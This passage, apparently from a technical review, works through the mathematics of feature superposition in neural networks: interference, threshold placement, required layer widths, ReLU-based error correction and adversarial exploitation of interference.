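- Its lowest score when present is 1 minus the combined size of its s − 1 most negative overlaps.

If a feature has fewer positive or negative overlaps than this, the sum includes only those it has. Each score occurs in some state, so a threshold for this readout exists exactly when the first score is lower than the second. In a network, every unit has its own bias, so different features can have different thresholds.

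In the pentagon with one active feature, a threshold of 0.65 has a margin of 0.35, because the largest positive overlap is 0.31. The coherence of 0.81 guarantees a margin of only 0.10, because it is set by negative overlaps, which cannot cause a misfire.

The improvement is smaller for random directions. Among 10,000 of them in 1,000 dimensions, a typical feature has a largest positive overlap of about 0.12. With four active features, its score stays below about 0.45 when it is absent and above about 0.66 when it is present, so a threshold of 0.55 works. Limits computed from the coherence of 0.19 would be 0.77 and 0.42, which would not guarantee that any threshold works. With five active features, even the limits computed from the typical feature's own overlaps just overlap each other. A guarantee for the whole layer still depends on the feature with the worst list of overlaps.

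### Probes that differ from the feature directions

A network can also use a probe w_i that differs from φ_i. Interference then depends more on each probe's overlap with the other features' directions than on the angles among those directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give an extreme construction. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors and add one long vector to each to make the feature directions. To make the probes, they add a second long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to each of the original vectors. The inner products between probes and feature directions stay close to those among the original vectors. Yet any two feature directions can have a cosine of about 0.9, and a probe can have a cosine of only about 0.1 with its own feature's direction.

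Such a layer gives accurate scores despite its very high coherence, but its probes must be long. With feature directions of length 1, each probe in this example has a length of about 10, so a disturbance of the activation can change a score by up to about ten times the disturbance's length. Garg and colleagues show that if all directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and the scores are nearly exact, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

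Changing the probes does not remove the Welch bound either. Borobia and colleagues scale each probe to give its own feature a score of 1, and prove that the same bound then applies to the largest overlap between a probe and another feature's direction. The scaling is necessary because halving a probe's length would halve both the interference and the signal. When F is much larger than n, the bound is about 1/√n. If s overlaps of that size had the same sign in one readout, they would add up to s/√n, and n would have to exceed roughly s². The bound does not prove that requirement, because it guarantees only one overlap of that size somewhere in the layer, and a failure needs about s of them in the same readout.

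### How wide the layer must be

Garg and colleagues prove that the width does have to grow almost as s², even with the best possible choice of directions and probes. They first consider features with strengths between −1 and 1, at most s of them non-zero, and require every score to be within ε of the true strength. For fixed ε, a width of order

s² log F

is sufficient, and a width of order

(s²/log s) · log(F/s)

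is necessary. The number of features can therefore be exponential in the width if s stays fixed, but doubling s requires nearly four times the width.

The first half can be proved with random directions. Garg and colleagues set every entry of each direction to 1/√n or −1/√n at random and use the same vectors as probes. At a width of roughly 4s² ln F/ε², all overlaps are below ε/s with reasonable probability, so s of them add up to less than ε. For a threshold of 1/2, ε = 1/2 is just enough but leaves no margin. A margin of 1/4 requires ε = 1/4 and four times the width.

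For the second half, they put all the overlaps in a table with F rows and F columns, where row i holds the overlaps of probe i with every feature direction. If the layer is too narrow, the following steps lead to a state with too much interference:

1. The table has rank at most n, because all the scores come from n numbers. A theorem by Alon states that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If the other entries are below δ and there are N rows, the rank is at least of order log N/(δ² log(1/δ)). Scaling the rows makes the diagonal entries 1, and setting δ to about ε/s gives the factor s²/log s. A table of lower rank must contain an entry larger than ε/s away from the diagonal.
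2. This argument also applies to any group of F/(4s + 1) features, so every group of that size contains a pair with a large overlap. Now draw a graph with the features as points and a line between every such pair. Turán's theorem limits how many lines a graph can have without containing a group of a given size whose members are all joined. Applied to the pairs without a line, it shows that at least 2sF pairs do have one.
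3. Each line stands for at least one large entry, and there are F rows, so some row contains at least 2s of them. By the pigeonhole principle, at least s have the same sign. Turning on those s features, while leaving the row's own feature off, produces interference larger than ε.

The last step uses only s active features, so the state is one that the readout was supposed to handle.

### What the binary result assumes about margins

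Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound on layer width for features that are either on or off, whatever probes and thresholds the readouts use. The theorem requires only that a feature's score exceed its threshold exactly when the feature is present. It assumes no minimum margin, so the bound holds even when the margin is vanishingly small, and requiring a fixed margin cannot lower it.

The proof scales each probe so that its own feature contributes 1 to the score. Since the readout must fire when that feature is active alone, the threshold is below 1. If s other features each overlap with the probe by more than 1/s, activating them together raises the absent feature's score above 1 and causes a misfire.

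The printed proof omits the case where the large overlaps are negative, but a similar argument covers it. The readout must report no features when none are active, so its threshold is at least 0. If s − 1 negative overlaps each exceed 1/(s − 1) in magnitude, they push a present feature's score below 0, and the readout misses it.

The theorem assumes only that s is less than √F, but its proof applies Alon's theorem in a way that requires F to exceed about 4s³, which is about 4,000 features for s = 10 and 4 million for s = 100. The theorem about strengths does state such a condition, equivalent to F > 5s³/ε².

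Adding a bias and an activation function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, does not avoid the bound, because neither can reverse the order of two scores. If ReLU(w·x − θ) is positive exactly when the feature is present, then w·x is higher in every state with the feature than in every state without it, so a threshold on w·x would detect the feature equally well.

This applies to guarantees that hold for every state. On average, a nonlinearity can help a lot, as Shi and colleagues show with two independent features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear estimate explains only half of each feature's variance, however rarely the features are active. With a ReLU, the estimate is wrong only when both features are active together, which becomes very unlikely as the features become rarer.

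### What a joint decoder saves

Basis pursuit can succeed at a much smaller width, of order s·log(F/s), and it recovers the strengths exactly. The table compares how the three expressions grow for a million features. The expressions leave out constant factors, so the numbers are not actual widths.

| Active at once, s | Sufficient for basis pursuit: s·ln(F/s) | Necessary for thresholds: (s²/ln s)·ln(F/s) | Sufficient for thresholds: s²·ln F |
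|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 20 | 220 | 1,400 | 5,500 |
| 50 | 500 | 6,300 | 35,000 |

The coherence guarantee for basis pursuit also required a width of order s², but for this decoder the requirement comes only from a weak method of proof. Shi and colleagues explain that a stronger property, restricted isometry, avoids this requirement. It holds when every sum of a limited number of directions has nearly the length it would have if the directions were orthogonal. Suitable random directions have this property at a width of order s·log(F/s), even though some pairs overlap too much for the coherence guarantee to apply. The result by Garg and colleagues rules out any comparable improvement for thresholds.

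Basis pursuit can attribute part of a feature's high score to other active features, whereas a readout that treats each feature separately needs a threshold that allows for the worst combination of interference from them. The lower bound applies to these separate readouts. Shi and colleagues note that it does not extend to decoders that perform further nonlinear computation.

The lower bound also depends on counting every possible state, including the few in which many overlaps have the same sign. *Random Superposition* (Edmonds, 2024) shows that for random directions the interference is usually closer to μ√s than to sμ, so a width of order s·log F is enough for simple thresholds if they are allowed to fail in rare cases.

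## Where should the threshold sit when interference is random?

If occasional errors are acceptable, a threshold does not have to prevent errors even in the worst case. The best threshold then depends on how often interference pushes scores across it, and so on the numbers of absent and present features as well as the size of the interference.

### How large the interference usually is

Suppose that the directions are random and have no connection with which features are active. The inner product of two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√n. An absent feature receives s such terms. Their variances add up to s/n, so the interference has a standard deviation of

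σ = √(s/n)

The interference is close to Gaussian. Li and colleagues use directions whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n, which makes the approximation nearly exact. The activation x contains only the active directions, so the direction of an absent feature is independent of x. Given x, the scores of absent features are therefore independent and exactly Gaussian with variance |x|²/n, where |x|² is close to s. Present features score about 1, with nearly the same spread.

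A layer of width n = 1,024 might have F = 16,384 features, of which s = 16 are active. The overlap between two features is then typically 1/32, or about 0.03, and σ is 0.125. As in the earlier layer of similar size, the coherence guarantees correct readings only when at most three features are active. The most harmful set of sixteen would raise the score of a typical absent feature to about 1.7, but that is more than thirteen standard deviations from the mean, so a randomly chosen set will practically never raise it that far.

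### Counting misfires and misses

Let Q(z) be the probability that a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. An absent feature misfires when its interference exceeds θ, and a present feature is missed when its interference falls below −(1 − θ). The expected numbers per input are therefore

misfires = (F − s) · Q(θ√(n/s))

misses = s · Q((1 − θ)√(n/s))

For the layer above, √(n/s) is 8, and the two counts change with the threshold as follows:

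| Threshold θ | Expected misfires | Expected misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.0005 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.089 | 0.0025 | 0.091 |
| 0.60 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| 0.65 | 0.0016 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 0.70 | 0.0002 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With the threshold at the midpoint, a readout errs about once in 32,000 readings, whether its feature is present or absent. Each input has 16,368 absent features and only 16 present ones, so nearly all the errors are misfires, and about 40% of inputs have at least one. Raising the threshold to 0.6 makes misfires forty times rarer. It also makes misses about twenty times more frequent, but they were so rare that this hardly matters, and only about 2% of inputs now have an error.

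The total is smallest where a slight increase in θ adds as many misses as it removes misfires. Setting the two Gaussian densities equal, each multiplied by its number of features, gives

θ = 1/2 + (s/n) · ln((F − s)/s)

which is 0.608 in the example, with a total of 0.023 errors per input. A feature whose score lies exactly at this threshold is as likely to be present as absent. By contrast, a feature that scores exactly 0.5 is 1,023 times more likely to be absent, because that is the ratio of absent to present features.

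The formula counts a miss and a misfire as equally bad. If a miss does c times as much harm, the logarithm becomes ln((F − s)/(cs)), so the midpoint is best only if one miss is as bad as 1,023 misfires. The formula also treats all features as equally common. For a feature active with probability p, the ratio inside the logarithm is (1 − p)/p. In the same layer, the best threshold would be 0.53 for a feature active on one input in ten and 0.72 for a feature active on one input in a million.

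### The limiting rule

For large F and s, a simpler argument gives both the threshold and the width. The largest of N independent Gaussian values usually lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Define

λ0 = √(2 ln(F − s)) and λ1 = √(2 ln s)

The highest score among the absent features is then about λ0σ, and the lowest among the present ones about 1 − λ1σ. A threshold fits between them if σ(λ0 + λ1) is less than 1, which means that the width must exceed

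s(λ0 + λ1)²

At exactly this width, the only threshold left is

θ = λ0/(λ0 + λ1)

Li and colleagues prove that the transition is sharp for Gaussian directions. In the limit, a layer wider than this by any fixed percentage makes no errors on almost every input, while the expected number of errors in a narrower layer grows without bound. Other probes do not help if each readout's probe and threshold depend only on its own feature's direction.

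With the threshold at the midpoint, the absent features determine the required width. Their highest score, λ0σ, must stay below 1/2, which requires a width of 4sλ0², or 8s·ln(F − s). When F is so much larger than s that ln s is negligible next to ln F, the best threshold approaches 1 and the required width approaches 2s·ln F, a quarter of the width required at the midpoint. At a fixed width, moving the threshold from the midpoint to its best value then raises the possible number of features to its fourth power.

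Li and colleagues note that basis pursuit needs a width of about 2s·ln(F/s) for a typical sparse set of non-negative strengths. In this limit, well-placed thresholds therefore need no more width than basis pursuit to find which features are active, although their worst-case guarantee needs a width that grows almost as s². Shi and colleagues note that bounds which seem to conflict often hold for different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors. Here, the two widths for thresholds differ because the worst-case guarantee must hold for every set of active features, not only typical ones.

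Real numbers of features are far from this limit. For sixteen active features, the formulas give these values:

| Features F | Limiting θ | Width at that θ | Width at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.65 | 731 | 1,242 |
| 1 million | 0.69 | 927 | 1,768 |
| 1 billion | 0.73 | 1,237 | 2,653 |

Even with a billion features, the midpoint needs only about twice the width that a well-placed threshold needs, not four times. The first row also shows why 1,024 dimensions in the earlier example are enough for a well-placed threshold but too few for the midpoint.

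The limiting threshold of 0.652 is slightly too high for that layer. It gives about 0.044 errors per input, compared with 0.023 at a threshold of 0.608. The layer is wider than the limiting 731, and extra width moves the best threshold back towards the middle because the correction in the earlier formula is proportional to s/n. That formula also gives 0.652 at a width of 731, but it gives 0.554 at 2,048.

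Li and colleagues correct for finite sizes differently. They replace λ0 and λ1 with the levels that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability 1/(F − s) and 1/s respectively, and split the remaining margin equally between the two kinds of error. In the example, the levels fall from 4.41 and 2.35 to 3.84 and 1.53, and the threshold is 0.644. All these thresholds give fewer than 0.05 errors per input, compared with 0.52 at the midpoint, so moving away from the midpoint matters much more than the threshold's exact position.

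The calculation must also include active features that these units do not read. Li and colleagues show that independent features of this kind increase the variance of the interference without adding any scores that could cross a threshold. If 48 other features are active alongside the 16, σ doubles and the required width quadruples. The best threshold also rises, so a threshold calibrated only on the features being read would be too close to the midpoint.

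### Units that read pairs of features

Many useful units depend on more than one feature. *The Ball and the Box* mainly studies a layer with one unit for every pair of features, where each unit should fire only when both of its features are active. The probe is φ_i + φ_j, so the score is about 2 when both features are active, 1 when one is and 0 when neither is. The midpoint threshold is therefore 3/2.

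Li and colleagues compare this threshold with the best one under two standards. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs per input to tend to zero, and the other requires the probability that every output is correct to tend to one. They find four different widths, given here as multiples of s·ln F:

| Standard | Midpoint, limit of very large F | Best threshold, limit of very large F | Midpoint, F = s⁴ | Best threshold, F = s⁴ |
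|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors on average | 16 | 4 | 20 | 13.3 |
| No errors almost always | 8 | 2 | 18 | 12.5 |

The right half of the table applies to cases such as 10,000 features with ten active. The four widths differ much less in these cases than in the limit, but the better threshold still reduces the width by about a third.

The average standard requires more width because units that share features tend to make errors on the same inputs. The critical pairs have one active and one absent feature. A unit that reads such a pair scores 1 plus the interference on both features, so with the threshold at the midpoint it misfires if the two amounts add up to more than 1/2. There are s(F − s) of these pairs, but they share only s active and F − s absent features. On a typical input, the largest interference is λ1σ among the active features and λ0σ among the absent ones, and no pair misfires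 if the sum of these is below 1/2. That requires a width of 4s(λ0 + λ1)², which tends to 8s·ln F.

The expected number of errors is the number of pairs multiplied by the error probability of one pair. Sharing interference between pairs does not change this number, which vanishes only at widths above 16s·ln F. Between the two widths, rare inputs with very many errors keep the average high. At a width of 12s·ln F, for example, some active feature has interference above 1/4 on only about one input in F^(3/8). On those inputs, the feature causes a misfire with every absent feature whose own interference also exceeds 1/4, and there are about F^(5/8) of those. The average is therefore about F^(1/4) errors per input, which grows with F although almost every input has none.

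The paper's title refers to a geometric picture of the same fact, in which each critical pair is a point whose coordinates are its two amounts of interference. Independent pairs would fill a disc, or ball. The real points form a grid inside a rectangle, or box, which lies within the disc. A unit misfires when its point lies beyond a slanted line, and at some widths the disc reaches that line but the rectangle does not.

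For units that read single features, both standards require the same width. With the best threshold when F = s⁴, that width is 4.5s·ln F, compared with 12.5s·ln F for units that read pairs. A network can therefore use a narrower layer if it thresholds each feature separately before combining the results.

Li and colleagues checked these results by simulation without constructing any directions. They knew the exact joint distribution of the scores, and only the extreme scores determine whether an error occurs, so in each run they drew the scores of the active features and just the few highest and lowest scores of the absent ones. With 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴ (about 10¹²) and a width 35% above the predicted transition, their equal-room threshold made every pair correct on 3,984 of 4,096 simulated inputs, compared with two for the midpoint.

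The transition is gradual. At the width predicted for its centre, only about 15% of simulated inputs were free of errors. For 99% of inputs to be free of errors, the width must be 1.54 times as large with 1,024 active features and 2.20 times as large with 64, again for F = s⁴.

The simulations also show that averages can be misleading. At the centre, the layer made at least one error on about 85% of inputs, but the expected share of wrong outputs was 7 × 10⁻²², because almost all pairs contain two absent features and are easy to read. Samples can also miss the rare inputs that produce many errors. At the 35% larger width, the average number of errors estimated from 4,096 inputs was 0.063, whereas the exact value is 0.327. In an extreme case with 1,024⁶⁴ features, far more than any network stores, all 4,096 inputs were correct although the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹. These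 simulations test the theory for Gaussian directions, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the result for complete correctness extends to directions that a network has learned.

### The parallel with decoding beyond half the minimum distance

Codes can also correct more errors when the errors are random. If a codeword from a random code picks up somewhat more than D/2 random errors, it is usually still the only codeword within that many errors of the received string. The decoder in the proof of Shannon's theorem can therefore search beyond D/2 and still nearly always be right.

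The number of active features in a layer corresponds to the number of errors in an error-correcting code. Sixteen active features is far more than the example layer's guarantee covers, and some sets of that size certainly cause reading errors, but a threshold of 0.6 gives error-free readings for about 98% of random sets.

Coding theorists can also handle the worst case beyond D/2 with list decoding, which Elias proposed in the 1950s. The decoder returns a short list of codewords that includes the right one, and other information may then narrow the list. A low threshold similarly produces a list of candidate features. At θ = 0.4, the example layer produces about eleven misfires per input but misses a feature on fewer than one input in 70,000, so its list of about 27 features almost certainly contains all sixteen active ones.

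Unlike a receiver on a noisy channel, a layer gains nothing from a second copy of the same message, because the same set of active features always causes the same interference.

### When features occur together

Correlation between features does not by itself change the distribution of the interference. If the directions are random, every set of s features is equally likely to cause an error when active together, however often that happens. But each layer has a single fixed choice of directions, so a set that causes an error does so every time it occurs. Any particular set is extremely rare when features are independent, but correlation can make one of these sets common enough to account for a noticeable share of the errors.

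Training has a larger effect, because it can adapt the overlaps to the correlations. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks put correlated features at right angles if there was room. Otherwise, the networks put them close together, which made their interference positive. Features that rarely occur together tended to have negative overlaps.

When overlaps have the same sign, their sum grows in proportion to s instead of √s. Suppose all sixteen active features in the example layer belong to one topic, and the directions within that topic overlap by +0.031, an ordinary size for a random overlap. Each present feature then scores about 1.47, and an absent feature from the same topic scores 0.50, four standard deviations above its usual mean. A threshold of 0.98 would separate the two. But when one of these features occurs among features from other topics, it scores about 1 with a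 standard deviation of 0.125, so it would fall below that threshold nearly half the time.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that positive overlap can still be useful. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of text, so the true features and their correlations were known. In one network, the direction for "Christmas" lined up with the directions for the months in which the word is common. An active "December" therefore raised the score of "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together cancelled out.

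The mathematics is simplest for a network without a ReLU. The best such network projects its input onto the n directions in which the data vary most. If the data lie entirely within these n dimensions, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference on feature i is

(1 − |w_i|²) · f_i

where w_i is the learned direction, which can be shorter than 1. The feature's own direction returns only a fraction |w_i|² of its strength, and the interference supplies exactly the rest. When the feature is absent, the interference is zero.

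This solution also uses smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to n, instead of about F when each feature has a direction of length 1. Accordingly, Prieto and colleagues saw more of it in narrow layers and in networks trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In a small experiment with twelve features correlated in a circle, like the months, a ReLU network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in pairs of opposite directions instead, and the ReLU removed the negative interference.

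Real text fits into n dimensions only approximately, so some harmful interference remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias still has to remove it. For a threshold readout, helpful overlap acts much like a threshold that depends on the context. In the example layer, if "December" raised the odds of "Christmas" tenfold, the best threshold for "Christmas" would fall by (16/1,024)·ln 10, or 0.036. An overlap of 0.036 between the two directions has the same effect, because it adds that amount to the score whenever "December" is active. This helps only while the correlation holds, and Prieto and colleagues note that interference lines up less well with the signal when new data have different correlations from the training data.

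### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An adversary who knows the directions and chooses the active features can undo the averaging by selecting those that overlap most with one probe. The interference then grows in proportion to s again. Li and colleagues prove that midpoint units for pairs need a width of order s²·ln F in this case, compared with s·ln F for random inputs.

An attacker can also disturb the activation directly. In the example layer, a disturbance of length 0.6 along a feature's direction adds 0.6 to its score, enough to bring an absent feature with no other interference up to the threshold. A disturbance of the same length in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.02. The activation has a length of about 4, so the disturbance is about 15% of its length.

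*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains how an attacker who changes the input, such as the pixels of an image, could exploit interference. A negative bias removes interference only while the total stays below the threshold, and an attacker can push it higher by slightly activating many features that overlap with the target. In the example layer, 1,000 features with an average overlap of 0.025 would add 0.75 to the target's score if each had a strength of only 0.03. The target would cross a threshold of 0.6, while each of the 1,000 features stayed far below its own threshold. The unwanted feature then becomes part of the next layer's input, where the attacker can use interference again.

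Experiments partly support this mechanism. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies toy networks and vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images. The correlations and sparsity of the data influenced how the networks arranged their features, and this arrangement helped predict which classes were easiest to attack and whether an attack on one network would work on another. These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. An attack uses whatever weakness requires the smallest change, and in a network with spare capacity that weakness may have little to do with interference.

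## What can a ReLU with a bias correct, and what can it only detect?

So far, we have only required a readout to detect whether its feature is present. But the readout also passes a number to the next layer, and unless that number is exactly 0 or 1, it still contains some of the interference. How much interference a unit removes depends on both its threshold and the shape of its activation function.

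### One cut-off or two

A feature's clean score is 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present. The deviation is the distance between the actual score and the clean score. A single cut-off at 1/2 corrects every deviation below 1/2, but a larger deviation towards the other clean score gives an undetected wrong answer.

A rule with two cut-offs, t and 1 − t, where t is below 1/2, treats scores below t as 0 and scores above 1 − t as 1, and flags scores in between. It corrects deviations below t, flags those from t to 1 − t, and gets larger ones wrong. The correction radius t and the detection radius 1 − t add up to 1, the distance between the clean scores. The minimum distance of a code similarly limits the sum of its correction and detection radii.

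The cut-offs need not be symmetrical around 1/2. In the earlier example layer, with 16,384 features in 1,024 dimensions and sixteen active, a single threshold of 0.6 gives 0.024 errors per input. Cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.7 give 0.0007 undetected errors per input, about 35 times fewer, but they also flag 0.65 scores per input as doubtful, mostly for absent features. A layer cannot have the message resent, so these flags are useful only if a later step can resolve them, for example by accounting for the interference from features that are clearly present.

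### Four activation functions

Write z for a readout's score. If the feature is absent and the interference is at most θ, then ReLU(z − θ) is exactly zero. If the feature is present with interference e, the output is 1 − θ + e. Dividing by 1 − θ restores the clean output to 1, but the result is then

1 + e/(1 − θ)

The unit therefore multiplies the error of a present feature by 1/(1 − θ), which is 2.5 for θ = 0.6. A single ReLU corrects errors only when the feature is absent. A higher threshold removes more interference from absent features but enlarges the errors of present ones.

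There are three obvious alternatives:

- A step function returns 1 above θ and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues use units of this kind.
- JumpReLU returns z unchanged above θ and 0 otherwise. It is common in sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions.
- The rounding function 3(ReLU(z − 1/3) − ReLU(z − 2/3)), from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, is 0 up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 onwards, with a straight line in between.

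In the table below, an output strictly between 0 and 1 counts as a flag, because neither clean score produces such an output. A shortfall is the amount by which a present feature scores below 1.

| Function | Absent: interference removed | Absent: interference flagged | Present: shortfall repaired | Present: shortfall flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at θ | up to θ | none | up to 1 − θ | none |
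| ReLU, rescaled | up to θ | θ to 1 | none | up to 1 − θ |
| JumpReLU | up to θ | θ to 1 | none | up to 1 − θ |
| Rounding | up to 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | up to 1/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 |

Because the distance is 1, the more error any of the four functions corrects on one side, the less it can detect on the other. The ReLU, for example, removes interference up to θ from absent features, so it can detect a present feature's shortfall only up to 1 − θ. It corrects no shortfall, so it can detect an absent feature's interference up to 1. This detection is of little use in practice, because about half of all present features have negative interference and therefore give outputs slightly below 1.

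The example layer shows how much the differences matter. The next table adds up the squared errors of all 16,384 outputs on a typical input:

| Function | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 256 |
| ReLU at 0.6, rescaled | 1.6 |
| Rounding between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.6 |
| JumpReLU at 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Rounding between 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Step at 0.6 | 0.024 |

Even the plain ReLU removes more than 99% of the error, since nearly all of it comes from absent features. The remaining error comes from the sixteen present features, whose errors the ReLU enlarges. JumpReLU leaves those errors at their original size. The rounding function does no better than the ReLU when its cut-offs are at 1/3 and 2/3, because about 63 absent features exceed 1/3 on each input. With cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.7, it comes close to the step function, but its slope between the cut-offs rises from 3 to 5.

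The step function gives the smallest error only because every feature here is either on or off. If features have different strengths, the step and rounding functions erase those differences, whereas JumpReLU preserves them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* recommends functions like JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders if networks keep every score within a small error of its true value. It cites suggestive evidence that autoencoders do better with JumpReLU (also called ProLU) than with a ReLU.

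### The biases that toy networks learn

The ReLU's one-sidedness explains much of what Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. They split the training loss by the number of active features. With five features, each active on 5% of inputs, 77% of inputs have no active features, 20% have one, and 2% have two or more. Inputs with at most one active feature therefore largely determine what the network learns.

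On an empty input, only a positive bias causes an error. When one feature is active, negative interference does no harm, but only a negative bias can remove positive interference. Even a bias that removes all of this interference lowers the output of the active feature, so the network has to lengthen its directions to compensate, which increases the interference.

The regular pentagon illustrates this balance. Feature strengths in the toy data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold also deletes weak features. If one feature is active at a time, a threshold of about 0.28 and directions about 1.17 long give the smallest average squared error, 0.016, compared with 0.053 for the best pentagon without a bias. Removing all the interference from neighbours while keeping an output of 1 for a full-strength feature would require a threshold of about 0.45. The best threshold is lower because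 letting some interference through reduces the distortion of weak features. Elhage and colleagues also observed slightly lengthened directions in their trained pentagons.

Training can also make positive interference negative. Shi and colleagues describe a toy network from the same study that computes the absolute values of features, using neurons that several features share. One neuron wrongly excites the output of an unrelated feature, and another inhibits that output strongly enough to make the total negative. The output ReLU then sets the total to zero.

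Negative interference does little harm only to the scores of absent features, because a ReLU with a fixed bias cannot restore a present feature's score after interference has lowered it.

### How errors grow with depth

Suppose each layer reads the features and writes them into new random directions for the next layer. In the example layer, interference has a standard deviation of 0.125. A rescaled ReLU with θ = 0.6 multiplies this by 2.5, giving an error of about 0.31 in the strengths of present features. The next layer adds its own interference and multiplies the total by 2.5 again, which brings the error to about 0.85, nearly as large as the signal.

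JumpReLU does not amplify errors, but they still add up across layers. After ten layers the accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so roughly one in six of the features that are present will score below 0.6. A step function removes the error at each layer unless the error pushes the score across the threshold.

Clean values matter even more if the layers also compute something. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* shows that even when a threshold reads each of two features correctly, the next layer may be unable to compute whether both are present if some scores lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. The proof uses a square centred on the origin, where one feature is present if the first coordinate is positive and the other if the second is. Points on opposite sides of a boundary can be arbitrarily close, and a layer of ReLUs with finite weights can separate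 them by at most a fixed multiple of their original distance. For further computation, scores must therefore be on the correct side of the threshold by some margin.

### A layer that rounds its neurons

The simplest way to clean a layer would be to give each feature its own rounding function. But this takes two ReLUs per feature, and a layer in superposition has fewer neurons than features. The error-correction layer in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* rounds the values of neurons instead. It starts from an activation in which every feature's score is within ε of 0 or 1, and it works as follows:

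1. Each feature gets a new direction, in which every neuron is used with probability 1/√(ns) and then has the value +1 or −1 at random. A feature therefore uses about √(n/s) of the n neurons.
2. The layer reads all F scores and adds each one, with the appropriate signs, to the neurons of its feature. Both operations are linear, so they combine into one matrix with n rows and n columns, and the scores never need neurons of their own.
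3. Without errors, every neuron would now hold a whole number: 0 if no active feature uses it, and usually +1 or −1 if one does.
4. A staircase of eight ReLUs per neuron rounds each value to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, provided that it is less than 1/3 away.

The interference condition follows from the second step. About F/√(ns) features use each neuron, and each contributes an error of at most ε with a random sign. The total error is therefore about ε times the square root of that number, which must stay well below 1/3. Up to logarithmic factors, this means that

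ε < (ns)^(1/4)/√F

The theorem in the paper asks for slightly more, with n/s instead of ns.

Collisions can also cause errors. The staircase can still represent the sum of two active features that share a neuron, but the sum of three or more can exceed its range. The expected number of neurons with three active features is of order √(s³/n), which is small if s is below n^(1/3).

After the rounding, the only error left is interference between features in the new code. Reading a feature means averaging over its √(n/s) neurons. The feature shares about one of these neurons with the other active features, so the error is about √(s/n). This is no smaller than the interference between random directions, but it does not depend on ε, so error does not accumulate from one such layer to the next.

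To imitate a logic circuit, the network alternates these layers with layers that compute ANDs. In a basic AND layer, each neuron adds up a random subset of features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. The average over all neurons connected to both features of a pair then shows whether both are active. If the inputs are clean, other active features can make this average too high but never too low.

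The error after an AND layer is about s/√n, because up to about s² pairs can be active at once. For small s, it satisfies the interference condition if 1/√n is less than n^(1/4)/√F, or

F < n^1.5

A network of width n and depth 2L can therefore emulate a circuit with L layers of about n^1.5 gates each, as long as few gates are on at the same time. This result ignores logarithmic factors and holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that meet this condition.

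Those factors are large at realistic widths. With 10,000 neurons, n^1.5 is a million, but a million features with four active would give each neuron an error of about 1.4 before rounding, which is far too large. To keep the expected number of wrongly rounded neurons below one, the layer could hold only about 3,700 features, fewer than it has neurons. With a million neurons, it could hold about 2.3 million features, compared with a billion for n^1.5. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the AND layer, whose width bound contains a logarithmic factor of about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features.

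### What has been proved since

Shi and colleagues describe their argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), a concurrent paper, gives a more complete result. It constructs networks that compute any chosen list of F pairwise ANDs with about √F·log F neurons and restore the output code exactly. The number of features can therefore grow almost as n² instead of n^1.5. The main construction allows only two active inputs at a time, and allowing up to s increases the width by a factor of order s·2^s·log F.

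The restoration is easiest to follow in a network that only rearranges F features. Each feature uses a small random set of neurons, all with positive sign. To read a feature, the network averages over its set, and the result is at least 1 if the feature is present and only about 1/log F if it is absent. The network then writes the features into their new places, again with a single n-by-n matrix. This leaves an error of less than 1/4 on every neuron, and a few further ReLU steps bring each neuron to exactly 0 or 1.

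One ReLU cannot do this alone, but two in succession can. For a value v within 1/4 of 0 or 1,

ReLU(1 − 2·ReLU(v − 1/4))

is exactly 1 if the clean value was 0, and exactly 0 if it was 1. The inner ReLU removes the errors around 0. The outer one works on the reversed scale, where the values near 1 have become the ones to set to zero. One-sided correction is thus enough for a deep network, provided that it can correct the two sides in turn.

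Adler and Shavit also prove a matching lower bound. There are F! ways to rearrange F features, and a network that can be set to compute any of them needs about F·log F bits of parameters. A fixed number of n-by-n matrices with a few bits per entry holds only about n² bits, so n must be at least of order √(F log F).

The limit holds even if the network makes mistakes, by an argument from coding theory in which each task's full list of correct answers is a codeword. If a network may be wrong on a fraction δ of inputs, two tasks whose answers differ on more than a fraction 2δ of inputs need different parameters, because no list of answers lies within δ of both. This is again decoding up to half the minimum distance. The limit applies to networks that must be able to perform every task in a large family, and Shi and colleagues note that one fixed task may need less width. Li and colleagues derived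 their sharp widths for a single layer reading an undisturbed code, so their result does not establish how errors behave in deep networks.

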